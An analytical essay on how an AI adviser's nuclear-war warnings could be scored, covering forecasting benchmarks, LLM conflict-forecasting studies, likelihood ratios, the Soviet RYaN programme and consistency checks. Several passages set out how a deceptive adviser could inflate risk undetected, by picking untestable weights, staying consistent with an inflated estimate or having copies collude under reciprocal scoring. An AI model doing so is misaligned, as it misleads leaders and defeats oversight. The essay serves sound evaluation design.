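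ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Software generates *dataset questions* from regularly updated sources, such as economic statistics, share prices and ACLED's conflict records. By May, AI systems had matched superforecasters on these. *Market questions* come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and more often need judgment about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

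The human side of the comparison is old. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and it warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.)

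It also suggests that AI systems may partly copy market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market price they received, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The 527 include the superforecasters, so this result doesn't show that humans are better. But an AI adviser that works from secret reports in a fast-moving crisis may have no reliable market price to copy.

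Newer results are stronger. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. A good AI adviser in 2026 can therefore have an excellent record on ordinary events.

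Nuclear warnings differ from those questions in two important ways. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and nobody has yet had time to test AI forecasts over several years. The last step is also a conditional forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought that AI had improved since but was still behind the best superforecasters. They are now using a strategy game to study conditional forecasting because they can replay a game from the same point with one thing changed, which they can't do with a real crisis.

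Good forecasters can also fail badly on a single subject. The best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the errors may come from the forecasters' usual method, which is to start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. This works well until the past stops being a good guide to the future. For nuclear use in a crisis between nuclear-armed states, the starting figure would be zero out of about two dozen crises.

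### How language models do on war

Forecasting fighting is closer to the adviser's job than answering questions about share prices. The least encouraging results come from studies of older models. Nemkova tested Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, both from 2024, on 660 of the monthly cases. Given only the country and the dates, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage relative to the amount of fighting. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the countries with the most coverage, so it missed all five escalations there. A simple statistical model that used only data on recent violence, without the country's name, did better overall than both. Giving the language models recent counts of violent events made their overall results worse.

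Llama's constant alarms show why the choice of score matters. Nemkova used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of escalations a forecaster catches with the share of its alarms that prove right. In the countries with little coverage, predicting escalation every time scored 0.403, slightly better than the statistical model's 0.400. The F1 score grades yes-or-no predictions and, unlike the Brier score, is not a proper scoring rule. Under F1, an adviser that constantly exaggerated could score as well as one that distinguished dangerous months from safe ones.

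Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave the same two models much more information, including 60 days of conflict data and other models' predictions. They asked whether deaths would jump in the next two weeks in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar or Ukraine. Making Llama diagnose why it was uncertain, and then address that cause, raised its F1 score from 0.278 to 0.379. But even after a statistical correction for poor calibration, its Brier score was about 0.166, the same as if it had always predicted the base rate of 21%.

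These results are weak evidence about current systems. AI now does as well as superforecasters overall on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which include conflict data. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the Middle East war that began in February 2026. They gave the models news reports up to each of 11 moments in the war and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. The models often reasoned well about military and economic pressures. They were less reliable on political signals, which an adviser would also have to read in a nuclear crisis. For example, their answers differed on whether Iran would formally leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

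One of the 42 questions was whether anyone could use nuclear weapons in the war. The models rated this very unlikely and nuclear threats more plausible. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, so their answer matched the outcome, but a probability of zero would have scored at least as well.

### Experts over 25 years

The best evidence on how forecasting skill carries over across subjects comes from human experts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that specialists and well-educated generalists had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than the others at predicting which countries would become declared nuclear powers, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. But on border changes, another subject within international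 security, specialists in border disputes and secession predicted no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092).

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation experts gave an average of 11% for the next 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No nuclear war happened, so lower estimates scored better, and the experts again beat the others, with 0.01 against 0.06 over the periods that had ended. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts did worse, with 0.85 against 0.73. The experts' lead therefore depended on the absence of a nuclear war, so it is weak evidence that they understood the risk better.

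Forecasters who expected more countries to get nuclear weapons were not noticeably more likely to expect a nuclear war. Those who expected nuclear war tended to believe that nuclear deterrence is fragile, which the proliferation questions did not test. The 1997 sample had only 34 forecasters, who had to answer in steps of 10%, a crude scale for rare events. Even so, their answers suggest that a forecaster's record on a related subject may reveal little about the beliefs behind its forecasts of nuclear war.

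### How much should a good record count?

A good record on proxies and ordinary questions should still earn an adviser some trust, because it shows that the adviser can weigh evidence and use probabilities sensibly. A bad record would be a good reason not to trust its nuclear warnings. Proxies are also a good way to detect an honest adviser's general habit of overstating danger. Suppose each of the five steps on the Carnegie ladder has a true probability of 10% and the adviser says 20% for all of them. It overstates the chance of reaching the top by a factor of 32, but a scorekeeper could discover the habit from clashes and casualties alone.

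An honest adviser might also be accurate on the lower steps and wrong about the upper ones, perhaps because it has learned from worried experts. Proxies would not reveal that error. Nor would they reveal the deception if an adviser deliberately gave the correct 10% for each of the first two steps but 30% instead of 10% for each of the other three. That adviser would overstate the overall risk 27-fold and still have a perfect record on every step that had been scored. An honest adviser of equal skill would have the same record, so leaders could not use it to tell which of the two they had.

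## Can the signs behind a warning be scored one at a time?

A warning of attack usually rests on many smaller observations. Before a nuclear attack, a state would probably disperse its missile launchers, cancel leave and move its leaders to bunkers. Each of these is an *intermediate indicator*, an observable sign that contributes to a warning. Analysts list the signs they would expect before an attack, watch for them, and raise the alarm if enough of them appear. American intelligence officers call this "indications and warning". Grabo's primer on the method, *Warning Intelligence*, treats military and political signs separately before combining them. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider tracking such signs one of the two most promising uses of AI in strategic warning. The other is working out what might follow a sudden shock.

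Signs come and go within days or weeks, so a scorekeeper could build a long record on them without waiting for a war. But an adviser can report every sign correctly and still exaggerate the danger.

### Facts, forecasts and weights

Suppose an AI adviser says there is a 70% chance that a rival will disperse its missile launchers this week. It then reports that the launchers have left their bases and raises its probability of attack from 5% to 20%. A scorekeeper can use satellite images to check, perhaps within days, whether the launchers moved, and then give the 70% forecast a Brier score. But the images can't show whether the move justified raising the probability of attack from 5% to 20%.

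That depends on the sign's weight, which analysts measure with a *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the sign is if the other side is preparing an attack than if it is not. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives the example of foreign troops deploying to a border. If an analyst thinks the deployment is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2. Bayes' theorem then gives the new odds of war as

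$$R=P\times L$$

where $P$ is the old odds and $L$ is the likelihood ratio. The adviser that went from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 20% (1 to 4) was treating the dispersal as almost five times as likely before an attack as at other times.

### The same facts, two warnings

Take an adviser that starts from a 1% probability of attack, or odds of 1 to 99, and then reports five signs, all correctly. If each sign has a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds become

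$$\frac{1}{99}\times 2^5=\frac{32}{99}$$

which is a probability of 24%. If each has a ratio of 1.2, the same five signs raise the probability only to 2.5%. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with either warning, although one makes an attack look ten times as likely as the other. The disagreement about any single sign is small, and neither ratio would strike most readers as absurd.

The adviser can also get the probability wrong when the ratios are accurate. Suppose all five signs come from one military exercise, which moves the launchers, cancels the leave and fills the command posts. Once the adviser has counted one sign, the other four add no information, and the probability should be about 2%. Zlotnick calls this problem "nonindependence".

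Leaving out reassuring signs does as much damage. Suppose the adviser watches for ten signs, each of which appears before 60% of attacks and in 30% of other cases. A sign that appears has a ratio of 0.6/0.3, or 2. A sign that fails to appear has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, so it should lower the probability of attack. If five signs appear and five do not, they largely cancel out.

| How the adviser treats the evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
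|---|---|---|
| Five signs, each with a ratio of 2 | 32 | 24% |
| Five signs, each with a ratio of 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Five signs of one exercise, counted once with a ratio of 2 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Five signs present and five absent | 1.9 | 1.9% |

### Learning a weight from past cases

The denominator of a likelihood ratio, which is how often a sign appears when no attack follows, is fairly easy to check because there are plenty of such cases. This rate sets a maximum for the ratio. If a sign appears in 60% of months without an attack, its ratio can't be higher than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, because the sign can't precede more than 100% of attacks. An adviser that gave it a ratio of 2 would be wrong however often the sign precedes attacks.

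The other half of the ratio is how often the sign appears before attacks, which can be measured only from actual attacks. If a sign appears in 30% of cases without an attack, a ratio of 2 means it precedes 60% of attacks, and a ratio of 1.2 means it precedes 36%. An 80% chance of telling these ratios apart would require data on about 25 attacks. The US military could estimate such ratios in Afghanistan, where it used an AI system called Raven Sentry to predict Taliban attacks, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues. Nobody can estimate them for nuclear attacks on nuclear-armed states, because there have been none.

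How often a sign appears without an attack is easier to estimate than how often it appears before one, but even that rate depends on which cases the scorekeeper counts. Suppose a nuclear alert happens in 2% of ordinary months, in 50% of crises that end peacefully, and before 60% of attacks. The alert is then 30 times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary month, but only 1.2 times as likely as in a crisis that ends peacefully. If the adviser has already raised its probability of an attack because there is a crisis, the correct ratio is 1.2, because using 30 would count the crisis twice.

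Zlotnick describes the same effect when a big power threatens a small neighbour. By the time troops move towards the border, grim warnings and shrill propaganda have already ruled out the possibility that nothing unusual is happening. The remaining possibilities are an invasion or very strong pressure short of one, and troop movements are almost equally likely under both. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the movements do little to distinguish the two when leaders most want to know.

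### One alert, three meanings

A state may alert its nuclear forces to send a message or protect its weapons, even though an alert may look like one of the clearest signs of danger. According to Perkovich's paper for the Nautilus Institute, most past actions that others could have taken for preparations to use nuclear weapons were gestures or protective measures. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, for example, the United States raised the alert level of its forces, including some nuclear forces. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, later said that he had wanted Soviet intelligence to notice, and that Washington was far from deciding to go to nuclear war.

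A state that wants its rival to fear an attack has a reason to imitate the signs of one. The better the imitation, the closer the likelihood ratio gets to 1. The Soviet alert of March 1969 seems to have been such an imitation. The Soviet writer whose newspaper article threatened China that September also wrote that there were "no noticeable preparations for war" in Moscow, which Perkovich takes as a hint that the alert was more about diplomacy than attack. According to a summary by CNA, an American research organisation, Beijing dismissed the first nuclear threats but took them much more seriously that summer.

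Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a CIA experiment in which analysts judged the signs of a Soviet attack on China one at a time. On 30 August 1969, the CIA asked six of its senior analysts for the probability of an attack in September, and their answers ranged from 20% to 85%. Each week the analysts listed the events that had influenced them, and Fisk's team merged the lists, removing duplicates so that the events would be roughly independent. Each analyst then estimated how likely each event would have been if the Soviet Union was about to attack, and how likely if it was not. A formula combined the answers. Reassuring events counted too, such as a week in which Moscow called up no reservists.

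For five of the six analysts, the formula always gave a lower probability than they gave by intuition. There was no attack, so the lower figures were better in hindsight. Fisk does not claim this proves the method is better, and one September without an attack couldn't have proved it, because an analyst who always said zero would have done even better.

The experiment was more useful for finding out why the analysts disagreed. Before it, they accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards there was a record of what each had considered and how much weight they had given it, although some still denied that events on the merged list had happened. Everyone agreed that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport on 11 September, but they disagreed about what the meeting meant. One analyst thought it was irrelevant to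 the chance of war, while another considered it a profound sign that there would be no war. Fisk wrote that the question of who was right remained open. Perkovich adds that Chinese leaders feared the visit was a "smoke shell" to hide a sudden invasion, which would make it a sign that war was more likely.

Perkovich proposes judging how serious a physical action is by asking whether it is secret, whether it is exceptionally hard to detect, whether it is rare, whether it involves nuclear weapons, and whether it fits an attack better than an attempt to protect forces. The more clearly the answers are yes, the more serious the action. He suggests a colour scale from white to dark red, with grey for missing information. The questions would make an adviser's reasoning easier to follow. But he calls such assessments subjective, and a scorekeeper would find the most serious actions on his scale the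 hardest to confirm.

### The Soviet search for signs of attack

The largest known attempt to warn of nuclear attack from a list of signs was a Soviet programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, prompted it in 1981 when he told KGB officers that their main objective was "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike. A directive of February 1983 gave KGB stations abroad 20 tasks, including monitoring blood bank supplies and the activities of church leaders. The National Security Archive (2018), which published the directive and Andropov's speeches, judges that many of these signs would have been very poor indicators, but that others, such as activity at missile depots, might have revealed a real attack.

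The list had grown by 1984, when the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* included more than 50 detailed signs in its political section alone. Among them are large numbers of official cars parked at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, and officials suddenly leaving dinners. All of these political signs point towards attack. Many would also occur together. A decision like the American invasion of Grenada in October 1983 could easily have brought official cars to the White House, called officials away from dinners and kept the Pentagon's lights on at night, even though no nuclear attack was planned.

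By 1986 there were 292 indicators, and East Germany's security service, the Stasi, reported that it could cover 226 of them. If each of the 292 had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, an average of about 15 would appear each month by chance. Whether 15 was alarming would depend on how much weight each carried and how many others had failed to appear. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer find no evidence in the Stasi's records that either service ranked the indicators, gave them numerical weights, or stated how many would mean an attack was coming.

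Reporting made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, said that officers had to pass on alarming information even if they did not believe it. The reports then alarmed headquarters, which asked for more. The last head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, though, remembered regular reports that a given country was not planning to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. The monthly summaries continued until at least April 1989, by which time they were recording NATO's removal of its own missiles.

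The KGB also had a computer model, which did use weights. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, described it in a secret 1990 report. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the report as saying that the model's database had more than 40,000 weighted elements. These reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it.

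| Soviet power (United States = 100) | Meaning in the model |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's reading by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB could not guarantee Soviet security |

The Soviet economy was falling behind, so the 45 may have been roughly right as a measure of relative power. But KGB analysts mistakenly treated Soviet weakness as a sign of danger, because they assumed that the United States might attack if it became superior enough. Confirming thousands of the model's figures on budgets, labour and raw materials would not have tested that assumption. PFIAB suspects that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers and it appeared to quantify a confusing situation.

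Sources disagree about how much any of this influenced Soviet leaders. The KGB sent the model's results to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, once a month. PFIAB could not tell how much they shaped the Politburo's thinking and found no evidence of military plans based on them, but it concluded that at least some Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American attack. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) likewise titled its conclusion "The War Scare Was for Real". Its author, Benjamin Fischer, later wrote in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that the stark tone of the KGB's cables had mesmerised him and that the Stasi's records allowed a more balanced view.

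The argument is mostly about November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The National Security Archive notes that the Soviet defence minister complained soon afterwards that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from real preparations for attack. A Soviet missile general recalled that his forces had gone on combat alert. But the archive finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. In *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, Miles argues that RYaN was still a small research project at the time, and that its supposed link to Able Archer rests on Gordievsky's testimony. The Stasi's records support him on the first point, since East Germany began systematic collection only in 1985. The KGB, however, had given its own stations their tasks in 1983.

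Both sides quote what Andropov told the head of the Stasi in July 1981. He said that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, and added, "Maybe I am wrong." The National Security Archive reads this as a belief that an attack was at least possible, while Miles reads it as a conclusion that the Americans understood the risks. Historians have had the transcript for years and still disagree about how much weight to give it.

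### Counting missiles and judging intentions

American analysts exaggerated too, and how quickly anyone could show it depended on what they had exaggerated. An exaggerated count of missiles took a few years to disprove. In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. That August, an American satellite returned its first photographs of Soviet territory, and in September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

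In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed a group of outside experts to write a rival assessment of Soviet strategy from the same intelligence. The group, known as Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, thought the CIA had concentrated on counting weapons and underestimated Soviet ambitions. It argued that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

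Some of Team B's claims about weapons could soon be checked. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the true number was less than half that. Team B also found no proof that the Soviets had a working system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. The Soviets would have tried to hide such a system, so finding nothing didn't rule it out, but it should have made the system seem at least slightly less likely unless they could hide it perfectly.

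Team B's main claim, about what Soviet leaders wanted, was much harder to check. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published a study that a Pentagon contractor had completed in 1995, in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. The study drew on interviews with former Soviet officials and concluded that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike. It was completed 19 years after Team B's report, and only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. It is also weaker evidence than a satellite photograph, because retired officials have reasons to remember their intentions as defensive.

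An AI adviser's warning will usually contain both kinds of claim. If the adviser warns that a rival has 40 launchers in the field and is preparing to use them, a good record of counting launchers is little evidence that it is right about the preparations.

### Can better rules fix the weights?

One remedy is to fix the weights during a calm period. The adviser would state how often it expects each sign before an attack and how often otherwise. It could not then decide during a crisis that a cancelled holiday was five times as significant as it had said before. Leaders could also see, as in Fisk's experiment, whether the probability rose because of new events or because the adviser changed how it interpreted them.

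With fixed weights, a scorekeeper can also test an adviser using only crises that end without an attack. If the weights are right, and the adviser allows for overlapping and missing signs, the combined likelihood ratio can reach 32 in at most 1 in 32 of these peaceful crises, or about 3%. An adviser that watched ten signs like those in the earlier example, but counted only the ones that appeared, would reach 32 in about 15% of them. The scorekeeper could reject an adviser's method if it reached 32 in at least three of 20 peaceful crises. This test would have about a 60% chance of detecting the mistake.

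However, the test checks only the adviser's estimates for peaceful crises. Suppose the adviser correctly estimates that a sign appears in 30% of them, but estimates that it precedes 60% of attacks when the true figure is 36%. The adviser will pass however many peaceful crises the scorekeeper collects, because the error concerns attacks and there have been none to compare it with. Writing down a weight early doesn't make it correct, and an adviser could deliberately exaggerate by choosing weights whose errors the test can't detect.

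Fixed weights can also become outdated. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick points out that even an analyst who believed these assurances should have given them less weight as time passed, because governments change their minds. Balakrishnan and colleagues want developers to keep retraining and re-weighting their warning models. This would probably make the models more accurate, but also harder to score because they would keep changing. A sensible compromise would be to allow changes but record the date and reason for each one.

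Another remedy is to make the adviser forecast reassuring signs as well as alarming ones. Perkovich gives several examples of reassuring statements. When Pakistan tested missiles during a crisis in May 2002, India's foreign ministry said it was "not particularly impressed". In October 2022, Putin denied any need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Western officials have responded to most reports of Russian nuclear threats by saying they saw no preparations. If an adviser regularly gave such events too low a probability, its poor record on them would be good evidence of a general bias towards alarm.

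The adviser could also say what it would expect to see next if its interpretation were wrong. In 1984 American analysts explained new high-level Warsaw Pact command posts as part of a one-time exercise. If so, the posts should have closed when the exercise ended, but PFIAB reports that they stayed open long afterwards. This counted against the explanation, though it did not prove that the Soviets feared an attack. Forecasts like this can expose a careless interpretation within months. They work less well against deception, because a state planning a surprise attack has reason to send reassuring signals. An adviser could correctly forecast Kosygin's visit to Beijing and still interpret it as cover for an attack.

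The remaining proposal is to have someone other than the adviser combine the evidence. This was the original idea behind the CIA's experiments. Zlotnick cites research suggesting that people judge single pieces of evidence better than they draw conclusions from the whole, so he proposes that analysts supply the likelihood ratios and a machine multiply them. With an AI adviser, a separate team could merge duplicate signs, add missing ones and calculate the result. That would remove much of the double counting. But if the team used the adviser's ratios, it would carry any exaggeration in them into the result.

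The team could choose its own ratios, but it would have no more nuclear attacks to learn from than the adviser. It could at least show leaders how much the choice matters by reporting that the same five signs imply a 24% risk with one plausible set of ratios and 2.5% with another. After reviewing the war scare, PFIAB similarly recommended that analysts present a few competing interpretations, each with a rough probability and a separate judgment of how dangerous it would be to reject that interpretation wrongly. Leaders could then prepare for an unlikely attack without anyone having to overstate its probability.

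The team would also need its own sources. If it saw only the signs the adviser selected, it would be in the same position as KGB headquarters, which received alarming reports because it had asked for them.

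## What can be checked without waiting for an outcome?

If an AI adviser puts the chance of nuclear use at 3% for this month and 2% for this year, it has made a mistake that can be found without waiting for an outcome. This month is part of this year, so the yearly figure can't be lower than the monthly one.

A scorekeeper can compare the adviser's answers with each other or with other forecasters' answers, or watch how the adviser behaves in a simulated crisis. These checks take at most a few weeks, so they would be very useful if they revealed exaggeration.

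### Do the numbers fit together?

The rules of probability limit what an adviser can coherently say. A crisis that leads to nuclear use can't be more likely than a crisis of any kind. The chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. Estimates for different periods must also be consistent with each other.

A real forecast shows how the last of these works. In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO at 0.067% over the next month and 0.8% over a year. If every month is equally dangerous, the monthly figure implies a yearly risk of

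$$1-(1-0.00067)^{12}=0.0080$$

or 0.8%, so the two figures agree. Samotsvety also thought that the crisis would probably ease with time, which makes the 0.8% a little high if anything. An adviser that gave the same monthly figure but 5% for the year would need the other eleven months to be about seven times as dangerous as the first, on average. That is possible, but the adviser should be able to say why.

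Consistency checks can also partly test conditional forecasts that nobody will ever score. In an October update, Samotsvety (2022) gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. American intelligence reportedly gave a 50% chance if Ukrainian forces encircled the Russians in Kherson. Anyone who accepted both figures had to put the chance of encirclement at 32% or less, because a higher chance would by itself have raised the chance of nuclear use above 16%.

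People fail these checks fairly often. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and how that chance would change if some event, such as fighting between Russia and NATO, did or did not happen by 2030. The overall figure has to lie between the two conditional ones, but some participants gave two conditional figures that were both lower than their overall figure. The researchers dropped fewer than 5% of the forecasts, but 50 of the 151 participants lost at least one. They attributed this to the length of the survey, which took a median of nine hours, so failing a check doesn't show that a forecaster is dishonest or knows little.

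AI systems make similar mistakes. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing whether a system's answers are consistent when people can't verify them. In these tests, GPT-4 forecast that sports records would sometimes get worse over time, although a record can only improve.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measured a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it at its own stated odds. Suppose an adviser gives nuclear use a 3% chance and the crisis it requires a 2% chance. The trader sells the adviser a three-cent ticket that pays a dollar if there is nuclear use, and buys from the adviser a two-cent ticket that pays a dollar if there is a crisis. The trader keeps the one-cent difference if there is no crisis, and also if a crisis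 leads to nuclear use, because the two payouts cancel. If the crisis ends without nuclear use, the trader wins an additional dollar.

Paleka and colleagues also found that language models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Consistency is therefore a useful early sign of skill on ordinary questions. The two are probably correlated because forecasters that reason carefully do better on both, but a careful forecaster can still start from the wrong estimate.

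An adviser that multiplies Samotsvety's monthly figure by ten would give 0.67% a month and, using the same formula, 7.8% a year. These figures break no rule of probability, and no trader could be certain of making money by betting against them. Their consistency shows only that they describe a possible world, which could be ten times as dangerous as ours.

A government can make a consistency check harder for an AI adviser to pass by running many separate copies and asking each one a single related question, so that no copy sees the others' answers. An adviser that improvised its exaggerations would soon contradict itself, but one that derived every answer from the same inflated estimate would stay consistent, whether it believed that estimate or had chosen it to alarm people.

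### Scoring forecasters against each other

If nobody can find out whether 0.8% was right, a scorekeeper can still check whether other good forecasters would have said the same. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for doing this. Forecasters with strong records are divided into two teams that cannot communicate, and each person predicts the other team's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

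This should reward honesty indirectly. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and report what it finds does best by looking for the true answer, because the other team will probably reach that answer.

The forecasters could also agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. All three could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers wins the prize if all three give it. But if they all know that at least one of them always does the work, and believe that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, the other two can only lose by skipping it.

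Karger and colleagues tested the method by asking 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021 to predict things that would be known by the end of the month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One competed for prizes based on Brier scoring, another competed for prizes based on how closely their answers matched those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group was entered in a prize draw regardless of accuracy. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

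| Group | People | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against real outcomes, and clearly better than no scoring. On another measure, which also counted how well people judged the range of possible results, it did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61). This is good evidence that the method makes people put in effort. But all ten questions were about ordinary quantities with plenty of data, so anyone who looked up the data would get close to the right answer.

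The other study used questions that nobody could fully resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021.

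The forecasters were much less accurate about deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported almost 379,000. Their median forecast for 2021 was 110,212, and the United States had already reported about 317,000 by the end of September. Forecasters who agree about which policy works best can all be wrong about how bad things will get, and here they underestimated it. People discovered the error within 14 months because Covid deaths are common enough to count.

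Karger and colleagues acknowledge several ways to game the method, some of which matter more for an AI nuclear adviser than for a Covid forecaster. For example, a forecaster who has read something the other team hasn't seen scores better by ignoring it. They propose using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But secret intelligence doesn't spread that way. An adviser with access to an intercepted conversation between Russian generals would score better by ignoring it, unless the panel had the same clearance.

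Another problem is collusion, which Karger and colleagues would prevent by keeping the teams anonymous. Copies of the same AI model can collude without knowing who is on the other team, because each can predict the others' answers from its own.

### How far apart are the judges?

Comparing an adviser's estimate with other forecasts can expose exaggeration only if those forecasts roughly agree, and on nuclear war they don't. The eight forecasters behind Samotsvety's figures, mentioned earlier, put the risk of dying in London within a month anywhere from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million. The highest answer was about 1.1 million times the lowest, a gap of six orders of magnitude (the Carnegie Endowment incorrectly reported seven). The combined estimate was 24 in a million without the highest and lowest answers, and 3.1 with them. Samotsvety reasonably preferred 24, but an adviser that gave that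 figure would look accurate by one method of averaging and eight times too high by the other.

Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think-tank New America, then made his own estimate, splitting the problem in much the same way.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
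| If so, well-informed residents have not been able to leave | 25% | 70% |
| Share of those present who die | 78% | 78% |
| Risk of death within a month | 24 in a million | 370 in a million |

Both columns multiply out correctly, allowing for rounding, so both would pass a consistency check. Yet one total is 15 times the other.

Comparing Scoblic's and Samotsvety's estimates step by step showed that part of the gap came from a misunderstanding. Scoblic had assumed that Londoners would start to leave only after a nuclear war had begun, while Samotsvety meant readers who would leave at earlier signs of trouble. Once this was clear, Scoblic agreed that such people would have a better chance of getting out, which removes a factor of almost three from the gap.

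Most of what remains is a real disagreement about whether leaders could stop a nuclear war once it had started. Samotsvety gives an 18% chance that the war would reach London, and Scoblic gives 65%. Scoblic points out that strategists have argued about this question since the start of the Cold War with very little data. He also quotes James Acton, who has studied nuclear weapons for more than 15 years and says he can't estimate even the order of magnitude of the risk of nuclear use.

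Perhaps eight forecasters and one critic are simply too few. The survey by Williams and colleagues was much larger, and its participants also had to predict the median expert's answer, so that the researchers could score them reciprocally long before 2045. These were the estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by then:

| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers |
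|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Members of the public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

An adviser that thought the risk was 1% could say 18% and still be within the middle half of the experts. Expert estimates were proportionally even more spread out on narrower questions. The median expert gave a 1% chance that a nuclear weapon would go off by accident before 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.05%. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.01% to 10%, a factor of a thousand.

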